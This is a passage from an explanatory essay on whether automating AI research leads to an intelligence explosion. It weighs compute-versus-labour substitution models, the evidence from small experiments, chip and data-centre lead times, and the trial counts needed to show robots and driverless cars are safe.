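One source of loss is that agents are best at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while a leading model has to be good at many things at once. Lambert thinks over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks. He remembers similar excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about software called AutoML that automatically searches for better network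 designs and settings, but it never changed his job.

Lambert also doubts that people can make use of so many agents. A researcher gains a lot from running three or four at once. Some can keep 30 or 40 busy, but hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day, and he expects AI systems to have the same problem when they take over assigning tasks. The last source of loss is the organisation. Small optimisations cost less than a million dollars a day in computing, but if agents were to use billions of dollars' worth, people in the company would probably argue over who gets the chips.

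In March 2026, Lambert thought it would be nearly impossible to direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem. Later that year, OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents together for 88 hours, and they solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Naam replies that the run shows how many agents OpenAI used, not how much each one contributed. A proof is also easier to check than a claim that a new training method will still work on a much larger model. Still, the run shows that a very large team of agents can do something original, which Lambert had expected to remain hard.

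A fast loop could also stall because AI speeds up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues describe such "growth spurts" with an example much like Amdahl's law. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total cost to 55%, so overall efficiency rises to about 1.8 times its original level. Even if AI kept improving that process, overall efficiency could never more than double. Progress would then slow until AI learned to improve the other process. Similarly, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

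Genewein and colleagues list seven things that could slow the way from human-level AI to something far beyond it, along with what might counter each of them:

- Good training data could run out, though models can also learn from simulations and from their own work.
- Investment, chips and energy might not keep up with demand, unless AI earns enough to pay for them or uses them more efficiently.
- Research could keep getting harder, but better AI might need fewer experiments.
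- Today's neural networks may turn out to be the wrong approach, in which case AI could help to look for a better one.
- Systems that learn from human concepts may be poor at forming new ones, although large groups of them might still achieve a great deal.
- Evaluation may fail to keep up with systems that are better than people, even if AI helps to build the tests.
- Governments or companies might slow AI down on purpose after an accident or a public backlash, with competition between countries pushing the other way.

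Genewein and colleagues do not predict which side will win in each case. They think self-improvement might fizzle out fairly quickly, or AI progress might keep accelerating.

The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance, which is high for someone on the sceptical side, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

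### The case that they will only delay it

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the best-known argument on the other side in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. They consider what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI research, which it cannot do yet. A software intelligence explosion is accelerating progress from AI improving AI software, with no added hardware.

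When AI systems do the research, making them more efficient also increases the research effort. If their efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of them. Eth and Davidson write r for the number of further doublings of efficiency that come from doubling the research effort. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, but if r is below 1, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

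Eth and Davidson conclude from past gains in software that r is probably a little above 1. The evidence is thin, and Davidson's later work uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Cunningham and colleagues use a rough value of 1 for essentially the same quantity, which they call the return to research, so the two sides are closer on this point than their conclusions suggest. Cunningham and colleagues get a feedback well below 1 because today's AI does only part of the research, so doubling its efficiency falls well short of doubling the research effort. A weak feedback loop now is therefore compatible with an explosion after full automation.

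Naam objects to the idea that twice as many AI researchers would produce twice as much research. In the experiments he reviews, larger teams of agents finish many separate problems faster but get only slightly better at problems that were too hard for a small team. If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power of 0.2, doubling it would take 32 times as many agents, and at a power of 0.1 it would take 1,024 times as many. Naam thinks the best available evidence points to even weaker returns. His objection to Eth and Davidson's view is stronger if AI progress depends on a few conceptual breakthroughs than if it consists of many small, separate improvements, which suit a large team. Eth and Davidson's r comes from the history of human researchers, who were not copies of one another.

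Long training runs seem to be a harder obstacle, since a new generation cannot help with research until it has been trained, and training a large model takes months. Eth and Davidson answer that some improvements don't require training a new model from scratch, such as better tools around the model or further training of the existing weights, and that a laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten its runs. If a new method made training four times as efficient, the laboratory could use a factor of two to train a better model and the other factor of two to cut a four-month run to two months. After three such gains, the run would take half a month.

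That cannot go on indefinitely, because updates within a run have to happen in order and the laboratory still has to test the result. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), another Forethought paper, argues that a period of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end when the time per generation could not get any shorter. If the first generation takes 100 days and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into 200 days, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict mathematical sense. If no generation can take less than ten days, the laboratory completes four generations in about 188 days and one every ten days after that. Progress is then exponential, which is still fast at about 36 generations a year.

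*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, turns this argument into a forecast. Davidson and Houlden estimate that, once AI has fully automated AI research, there is about a 60% chance that software improvements will produce more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace in a single year, and about a 20% chance that they will produce more than ten. The first outcome doesn't require self-improvement to compound. If automation makes research four times as fast and the pace then slowly falls, a laboratory could still make three years' worth of progress in the first year.

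Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives a chance of about 50% that the software loop alone could sustain accelerating progress, leaving aside any human effort to slow it. It also considers two other loops, one in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. Those could keep progress going if software improvements ran out, but building factories takes longer than editing code.

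All of these figures assume full automation, so they cannot be compared directly with Erdil's, which also depend on when automation arrives. Forecasts about dates have shifted a good deal. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software) would triple by 2029. The median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of past predictions, gave it 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor autonomously would exist by the end of 2028.

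Until November 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is that in three years AI went from unreliable arithmetic to solving mathematical problems that no one had managed to solve. He argues, in a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), that AI research resembles mathematics because both reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from different fields, and because computers can check the results.

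Patel calculates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a human one, because it works ten times as fast and around the clock. This alone would do little for a laboratory that spends most of its time waiting. The hypothetical laboratory's 100-day cycle, for example, would still take almost 61 days. Patel's conclusion follows only if the extra thinking also reduces the waiting, by leading to better experiments or quicker ways to test an idea.

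### Where the two views part

The disagreement about experiment compute, the computing power a laboratory spends on research runs, concerns that last step. Lambert expects the final bottleneck to be the time it takes to run experiments and the intuition of the best few researchers. Eth and Davidson think that a large and capable automated workforce would get more out of each chip. In economic terms, they disagree about whether thinking and computing are complements, so that a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve, or substitutes, so that more of one makes up for less of the other.

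Neither side thinks that chip factories can double their output in a week, but a self-improvement loop made entirely of software would avoid most physical constraints. The two sides disagree about whether AI can learn to do most jobs without much experience of them. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, people who expect a fast takeoff think that AI could train mostly on artificial data and would need only a little real-world experience to confirm that it had learned the right things. Others expect getting real-world experience to take much longer.

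Patel's comparison with mathematics holds only to the extent that a computer can tell good AI research from bad. Genewein and colleagues warn that self-improvement may stall or degenerate if evaluation does not scale up as fast as the systems do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest how both camps could be partly right. Progress might accelerate in abilities that are easy to test, including those that make AI software more efficient, while hard-to-test abilities such as judgement improve at the old pace. The loop could then sustain itself, because it needs only the skills that improve algorithms, but the effect on the wider economy might be much smaller.

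Current data do not show which view is right, partly because the data change so quickly. Naam's figures stop in July 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour human research tasks that the company's agents completed rose from 23% to 46%, which is still less than half. METR, with extensive access to Anthropic, found that the company was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), however, mentions sceptics who point out that Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing even faster.

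Even a doubled rate of progress would be poor evidence that self-improvement is compounding. In Burtsev's model, a laboratory can double its pace by buying chips while R stays at 0.5, and one whose R has just passed 1 may show no visible change for some time. Researchers would have to measure how much each generation of models adds to the productivity of research on the next, and how much harder that research has become, to tell these cases apart.

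Both camps predict what will happen if nobody intervenes. A third view is that safety review ought to be the limit, whatever the other limits are. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the safety researcher Paul Christiano expects very rapid progress very soon and wants a pause until alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and security are much better. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed legislation to pace the most advanced AI without a general pause. Noahpinion objects that slowing down would not prevent an explosion if one is possible. Halving the rate of progress might only move it from 2032 to 2037. In Burtsev's terms, a review that only adds waiting time leaves R unchanged, but a rule that keeps a new model out of AI research until it passes review lowers χ during that period.

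## Whether more reasoning can replace computing experiments

A large training run occupies physical chips for months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, which is 86 million chip-hours at the low end of both ranges. Even a trial a hundredth that size would take about three times as much computing as the main run of SmolLM3, Hugging Face's small model. A team of agents could propose a thousand such trials in an afternoon, but running them all would take ten times as many chip-hours as GPT-4.5's final run.

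Smaller trials would eliminate the queue if they gave the same results, but the benefits of some methods appear only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Better methods made pretraining about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and about 2.5 times at the largest scale. Over five years, that is an eightfold gain for small models and a nearly hundredfold gain for the largest, so tests on small models alone would have shown less than a tenth of the benefit.

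This may partly reflect what researchers were looking for. Laboratories expected to have more chips every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that make good use of many chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an AI system told to improve itself on a fixed number of chips might instead find methods that get more out of small runs, as academic groups do now.

### Where the chips go

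Large AI companies spend far more on computing for research and development than on the final training runs of the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development and $1.8 billion on computing to serve users. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final training runs of released models made up 9.6% of that $5 billion. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese companies are 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data, other research and unreleased models. These estimates have wide error bars and measure spending rather than calculations performed. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculations, because chips sit idle more often between small experiments than during a long final run.

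SmolLM3, by contrast, used more than twice as much computing in its main run as in its experiments. A company that follows others can skip many experiments because the leaders have already shown what works. Denain and Wu think this may explain why MiniMax used a higher share of its computing for main runs, though Z.ai, which is also behind the leaders, doesn't fit this explanation.

The newest figures, from Anthropic's IPO filing, show that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At most 27% went to serving customers, down from 44% a year earlier. At least 66%, a figure partly estimated by Tom's Hardware, went to training, research and internal use. The filing does not separate spending on experiments from spending on final training or on running Claude for Anthropic's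 staff.

AI agents that design experiments need chips, and so do the experiments. Anthropic treats its computing power as one resource shared by all its work, so a chip that is running an agent cannot run an experiment at the same time.

More chips do not automatically relieve the shortage. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If its largest training run also triples in size, the company can run no more near-frontier experiments (those close in size to the largest runs of their time) than before. It therefore matters how much faster a laboratory could go with far more reasoning but no more chips.

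### A ceiling on unlimited thinking

Economists have a standard formula for how two inputs combine. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

- Y is the pace of progress in AI software, with today's pace set to 1.
- K is experiment compute, with today's amount set to 1.
- L is cognitive labour, the thinking done by people and AI systems, also set to 1 today.
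- a is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. Davidson uses 0.5, which makes a little more of either input equally useful today.
- r measures how well one input can stand in for the other. (It has nothing to do with the r in Eth and Davidson's earlier report, which measured the return to research.)

If r is positive, compute and labour are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If r is negative, they are complements, and a shortage of chips puts a ceiling on output. If r is zero, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a). Adding labour can then raise output without limit, but each further gain of the same size takes more labour than the last.

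When r is negative, Y has a ceiling. If K stays at 1 while L grows, L^r shrinks towards zero and Y approaches a^(1/r). With a at 0.5 and r at −0.2, that ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so adding AI researchers can never make progress more than 32 times as fast as today.

The table gives the pace for different amounts of labour, with a at 0.5 and no extra chips.

| r | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
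|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 316 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

With ten times the labour, the value of r makes little difference unless r is strongly negative, but with 100,000 times the labour, it determines whether progress is twice as fast or hundreds of times as fast.

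### The objection from factories

Nobody has a good measurement of r for AI research, so researchers at Epoch AI used an estimate from manufacturing. In a post that Forethought quotes, they cite a 2014 study by the economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval, which put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American factories at 0.7. This elasticity equals 1/(1 − r), so 0.7 corresponds to an r of about −0.4 and a ceiling of about 6. Epoch AI's researchers argued that complementarity this strong would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

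Davidson couldn't tell where the tenfold figure came from. One way to get it is to track how the feedback changes as AI improves. Suppose the feedback starts at 1.2 and doubling AI's efficiency doubles the labour. As labour grows and the supply of chips doesn't, each extra 1% of labour adds less to the pace of progress, and the feedback falls in proportion. At an r of −0.4, the feedback drops below 1 once labour has grown 2.3-fold. At an r of −0.2, this takes 5.4-fold growth, and at −0.1 it takes 29-fold growth. Progress would still be faster than today, but it would stop accelerating by itself long before it neared the ceiling.

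One of Davidson's replies is that the ratio of labour to capital in the factory studies typically varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. He is right that this is a serious problem. With twice the labour, the formula gives a pace of 1.41 if r is 0 and 1.38 if r is −0.4, so data from such a narrow range can hardly distinguish a low ceiling from no ceiling. This makes the factory estimate weak evidence, but it gives no reason to think the true ceiling is high.

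Davidson also points out that estimates of r over longer periods are usually closer to zero. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that this is because producers eventually invent methods that suit whatever they have plenty of. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, since a way of doing research with fewer large experiments would need testing against large experiments. In the extreme case, he notes, unlimited AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and need no experiments. He does not suggest this is practical, and AI researchers running on chips would use far more computing this way than the experiment would.

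Another reply is that factory studies count workers, whereas AI researchers could also become smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. If they are right, the ceiling of 5.7 is too low, because better human staff alone would exceed it. Eight guesses are weak evidence, though, and the formula can also count one brilliant researcher as many ordinary ones, in which case the ceiling still applies. The reply works only if better researchers can do something that more researchers cannot, such as designing an experiment that gives the same answer with a tenth of the chips. Good researchers do seem to do this, so comparisons with factory workers are misleading here.

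The most important reply to the argument for a ceiling is that better algorithms can reduce the compute each experiment requires. Research needs experiments, and chips are only a means of running them. If a new algorithm makes training twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Reasoning and experiments then grow together, and the argument no longer applies, because it assumed that one of them was fixed. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* had already warned that software progress may not greatly reduce the compute that the necessary experiments require. It also notes that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because better chips let researchers explore more complex algorithms.

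Whether more efficient training allows more experiments depends on how the laboratory uses the gain. Suppose its largest run takes 100 units of computing, an experiment at 1% of that size takes one unit, and training then becomes twice as efficient. If the laboratory still spends 100 units on its largest run to get a better model, a 1% experiment still takes one unit, and it can run only as many as before. If it keeps the model's capability fixed, the largest run takes 50 units and a 1% experiment takes half a unit, so it can run twice as many with the same computing. Davidson's reply is therefore sound for a laboratory willing to stop improving its best model for a while, but weaker for one that uses every gain to improve it.

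Davidson gives two replies to the objection that only near-frontier experiments count. First, researchers may learn to extrapolate from smaller and smaller runs. Second, he argues that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of chips. This is good evidence against very strong complementarity, but it does not rule out a moderate bottleneck. If the number of such experiments had halved while labour grew tenfold, the formula would give a 5% drop in research effort at an r of −1, but a 46% rise at an r of −0.4.

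His last reply is that there are several ways to improve AI, and only one has to work. Better tools around a model or better training data may need few large experiments. AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication is an example, but it shortened Gemini's training by only 1%. This shows the weakness of the reply, since one working method is enough only if it produces large gains.

Davidson also thinks the ceilings from factory data are too low to believe. After talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He concludes that r is most likely between −0.2 and 0. His judgement is informed intuition about the quantity in dispute, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

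Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10% to 40%. He defines this as effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. If software efficiency normally triples each year, that is about ten and a half years of progress in one. If progress could speed up at most 5.7-fold, such an explosion would be ruled out, because a year would bring only about a 500-fold gain. Davidson calls the numbers very tentative and isn't sure that he and Epoch AI disagree about the overall conclusion.

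### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the factory figure with one from AI companies. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each, they estimated staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the amount of computing used for research.

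Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. If chips become cheaper compared with staff, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more chips per employee. The easier it is to replace thinking with computing, the bigger the shift. The equation is:

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage, p is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

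Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58. At that elasticity, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee if wages double relative to the price of compute. In Davidson's formula, this σ corresponds to an r of about 0.6, so there would be no ceiling.

They then counted near-frontier experiments instead of chips, dividing research compute by the compute used for training, and estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

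The same purchases of computing can support both answers. In a hypothetical example, the price of computing falls to a tenth over several years, while a laboratory's largest training run grows 1,000-fold and its purchases of research compute grow by the same factor. Counted in chips, the laboratory bought 1,000 times as much after a tenfold fall in price, which looks like ready substitution of computing for reasoning. But an experiment at 1% of the largest run now takes 1,000 times as much computing and costs 100 times as much. The laboratory still runs as many of these experiments as before, which suggests that it cannot do without them.

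The result for near-frontier experiments also depends heavily on the assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu took this ratio from a reported figure for OpenAI in 2024 and applied it to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they acknowledge that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu's later figures suggest that the line between training and research is also unclear, since final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development spending in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed the same over time, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

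The estimate based on chips also has problems. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. With a at 0.5, that would put the ceiling at around 325 times today's pace. They also treated all labour as equally skilled, so their data cannot be used to test Davidson's point about smarter researchers. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

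In the study's model, if thinking and experiments are complements, AI progress can explode only if new ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. The condition is less strict if better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, which depends on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

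### Whether small runs predict large ones

The most direct evidence is about training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to a billion weights on 25 collections of text, repeating the runs with three random starting points. They then checked whether the collection that looked better on a small model was also better on a larger one. Rankings from models with 150 million weights picked the better collection about 80% of the time. This method did better than eight more complicated ones that extrapolated from several model sizes.

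Guessing between two collections would be right half the time, so 80% accuracy is useful, but a team making ten such choices would expect to get two wrong. The larger models had only about seven times as many weights as the small ones, but the gap between a small-scale experiment and a leading model is far wider.

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Madry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, also found that the predictions of small and large models generally correlate highly when the training data changes. However, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that small runs can mislead when every model is trained with the same settings, which teams usually do to make the comparison fair. Different data can call for different settings, and even minor adjustments to the settings can reverse the conclusion about which data is better. More thought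 can help here, because a researcher who understands the problem can design a better small experiment without using a larger model.

A model's performance is easier to predict when only its size changes. Researchers at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab have written a guide to estimating a large model's performance from smaller models in the same family, according to MIT News. A new architecture has no smaller models to extrapolate from, so a laboratory has to train a family of them first. Even then, a large run can give unexpected results, as Hugging Face found with SmolLM3 and Anthropic found with its agents' weak-to-strong method.

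Small runs therefore seem good at ruling out poor choices among familiar options, but less reliable for testing new methods meant for much larger models. More reasoning can replace many of the experiments that compare familiar options. The published evidence doesn't show how far it can replace experiments on new methods for much larger models, and Gundlach's figures suggest that much of the past progress came from such methods.

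### Measuring the trade-off directly

Cunningham and colleagues propose that laboratories randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. Random assignment would avoid a problem with the historical data, where the companies with the most chips also tended to have the most staff and money, and perhaps the best ideas.

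Such a trial would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing some of the people with AI agents. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Asking managers how much faster progress would be with twice the researchers would probably not help much in estimating r. By the formula, progress would be 1.41 times as fast if r is 0 and 1.33 times as fast if r is −1, and no manager can estimate precisely enough to tell these apart. A useful trial needs a much larger change, such as cutting a team's compute to a hundredth, which requires no hiring. The team would work at 10% of its former pace if r is 0, 6% if r is −0.2, 4% if r is −0.4 and 2% if r is −1. It would also need time to adapt, because a team used to large experiments would do badly at first and make compute look more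 essential than it is.

Agents also make it affordable to vary the amount of labour widely. METR has tried something close to this with NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train faster. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' curve came from a single run, and their costs included both thinking and chips, so the result doesn't show which of the two limited progress. A trial that varied them separately could show this.

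None of these trials would show whether small experiments can guide the largest training runs. To find out, a laboratory would have to rank a set of new methods on small models and then test all of them at close to frontier scale, including those that ranked low. Only a few companies have enough chips to do this, and they would have to use some of those chips on methods they expect to fail.

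## What has to be tested in the physical world, and how long that takes

AI improvements differ in how much they depend on anything outside a computer. A computer can write, run and time faster training code without any outside help. New chips, data centres and power plants limit AI progress indirectly, because they have to be built before they can add to the computing that AI runs on. Robots, driverless cars and drug research depend on the physical world directly. So do questions about how people react, such as whether months of talking to a chatbot harms its users. Work in these areas needs physical experiments, meaning tests whose results depend on events outside the computer.

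In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei listed five limits on what intelligence can achieve by itself: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, constraints that people impose, and the laws of physics. For example, a more intelligent scientist can't make cells and animals grow faster just by being more intelligent. Amodei expected AI to find ways around many of these limits in time, and guessed that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. That forecast is bold, but the speed-up is only about tenfold, even though the essay imagines millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate. If ten is the maximum speed-up, Amdahl's law implies that a tenth of the original work still takes as long as it did.

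### From a chip design to a working data centre

To make a better AI chip, engineers decide what it should do, lay out its circuits and check the layout in simulation. All of this happens on computers, and AlphaEvolve already helps Google with it. A factory then builds up the circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, wrote in 2021 that this takes 12 weeks on average and up to 20 for advanced chips, and that packaging and testing can take another six. Finally, someone has to install the chips where there is enough power and cooling. In 2024 the AI company xAI opened its first large data centre in Memphis after 122 days of work, but it used an existing factory building. A site that needs a new building and a new grid connection usually takes years.

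The table adds these times up, with an assumed year for the design.

| Stage | Original time (weeks) | Instant design (weeks) | Instant design, but the first batch is faulty (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and simulation | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Fabrication | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Packaging and testing | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Installation | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Total | 95 | 43 | 69 |

If design were instant, the whole process would be 2.2 times as fast. After that, AI helps most by catching faults before the layout goes to the factory, because each faulty batch adds 26 weeks. A factory works on many batches at once, so these weeks delay a new design but don't limit how many chips the factory produces.

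Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the delay for a software improvement at about three months, the time needed to train a new model. Better chip technology takes many months to reach factories and produce a stock of new chips, and building extra factories takes years. Forethought expects AI to take over chip research later than software research, partly because chip engineers pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice and partly because their experiments happen in the physical world.

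By the same paper's very rough estimates, the slow loops are also more likely to keep accelerating once AI does all the work, with a chance of about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Doubling the research effort on hardware has historically produced about five doublings of computing per dollar, compared with an estimated 1.2 doublings of efficiency for software. If that is right, physical delays affect when AI progress speeds up more than whether it does. Still, a loop with a long delay cannot compound quickly, however strong its feedback. In Burtsev's model, with a feedback of 2 and a delay of 43 weeks, the effect of an improvement would double only every ten months.

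### Robots that learn by practice

When a coding agent writes a faulty program, a test fails within seconds and the agent starts again from a clean copy. In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) contrast this with a robot arm that keeps failing at the same grasp. The arm may never have learned how to recover a slipping object, or it may mistake a light touch for a firm hold. A record of the failure doesn't show which problem caused it, so the robot may need another trial with a force sensor to find out what to fix.

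Every trial takes robot time, and often a person has to put the object back. Some robots learn to reset the scene themselves, so people only occasionally have to step in. Practice also wears out grippers, and calibration drifts, so the robot is slightly different by the hundredth trial. Robots practise within safety limits because a laboratory can't reverse physical damage the way it can restore earlier software. Those limits can become inadequate as a robot improves itself. If a new controller moves the arm faster, a guard that engineers tested on the old controller may react too late.

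Using more robots shortens testing but makes it less efficient. In a system called ENPIRE, AI coding agents rewrite a robot's training software between trials. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, one agent with one robot took about five hours to reach the target, and eight agent-robot pairs took about two. The eight robots therefore used about 16 robot-hours, compared with about five for the single robot, and the agents' token use grew faster than the number of robots.

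In a physical test, the model's thinking can take longer than the robot's movements. Luo and colleagues cite a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a humanoid robot, in which the model spent about 90% of each run thinking and one attempt to handle an object took over an hour. A model that thought instantly would have finished in about a tenth of the time. On other robots, overheating motors cut some trials short, which faster thinking would not have prevented.

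Luo and colleagues find many robots that improve with practice, and some systems whose training methods also improve. None of the physical studies they review has isolated a gain from recursion, in which lessons from earlier improvements help a system make better improvements later. They propose a two-round test of the improver, meaning whatever revises how a robot learns, such as a program that rewrites the scoring rule for grasps.

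In the first round, researchers compare two versions of the improver, one from before it learned from a series of earlier repairs and one from after. They give both versions the same new failures, and each version writes a training procedure. Two identical robots then train, one with each procedure. If the robot trained with the later version's procedure does better, experience has made the improver better at writing training procedures.

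In the second round, the experienced improver makes two revised versions of itself, one with the lessons from those repairs and one without them. Each version writes a training procedure for another identical robot. The result counts as recursion only if the version with the lessons beats both the other version and the original improver.

The whole test needs four trained robots with 300 practice runs each, so one repetition takes about 1,200 runs, not counting evaluation and resets. If a run takes two minutes, one robot could do them all in 40 hours, which many university laboratories could manage. Building up the improver's experience takes longer, because every repair it learns from needs its own round of training and physical trials. A hundred repairs at 300 runs each would take 1,000 hours, while a coding agent whose tests take a minute could try a hundred repairs in under two hours.

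### How many trials it takes to show that failures are rare

Testers can discover within a morning that a robot drops one object in ten, but they need far longer to find a fault that kills one person per hundred million miles of driving, even if the system never changes.

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. For a clean record to rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, this chance has to be 5% or less:

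n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

So zero failures in n trials shows, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3/n.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated how much test driving driverless cars would need. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

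This is the most favourable case. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and would have only a 5% chance of passing. For an 80% chance, they would have to be about 13 times as safe. A single death raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the distance needed to about 435 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock also worked out how far the cars would have to drive to answer stricter questions.

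| What the test should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The failure rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement on human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

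Smaller improvements take more driving to prove. If the cars reduced deaths by 5% instead of 20%, showing this would take 215 billion miles of driving, or nearly 10,000 years for the same hundred cars. An improvement cycle that adopts many small gains could therefore never test each one by its effect on road deaths.

The formula also applies to software. To show that a model misbehaves in at most one conversation in a million, a laboratory needs three million conversations without misbehavior, which thousands of copies of the model could produce in a day. The result is only as reliable as the test conversations are realistic, but the trials can all run at once without hurting anyone.

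### What Waymo's cars have shown

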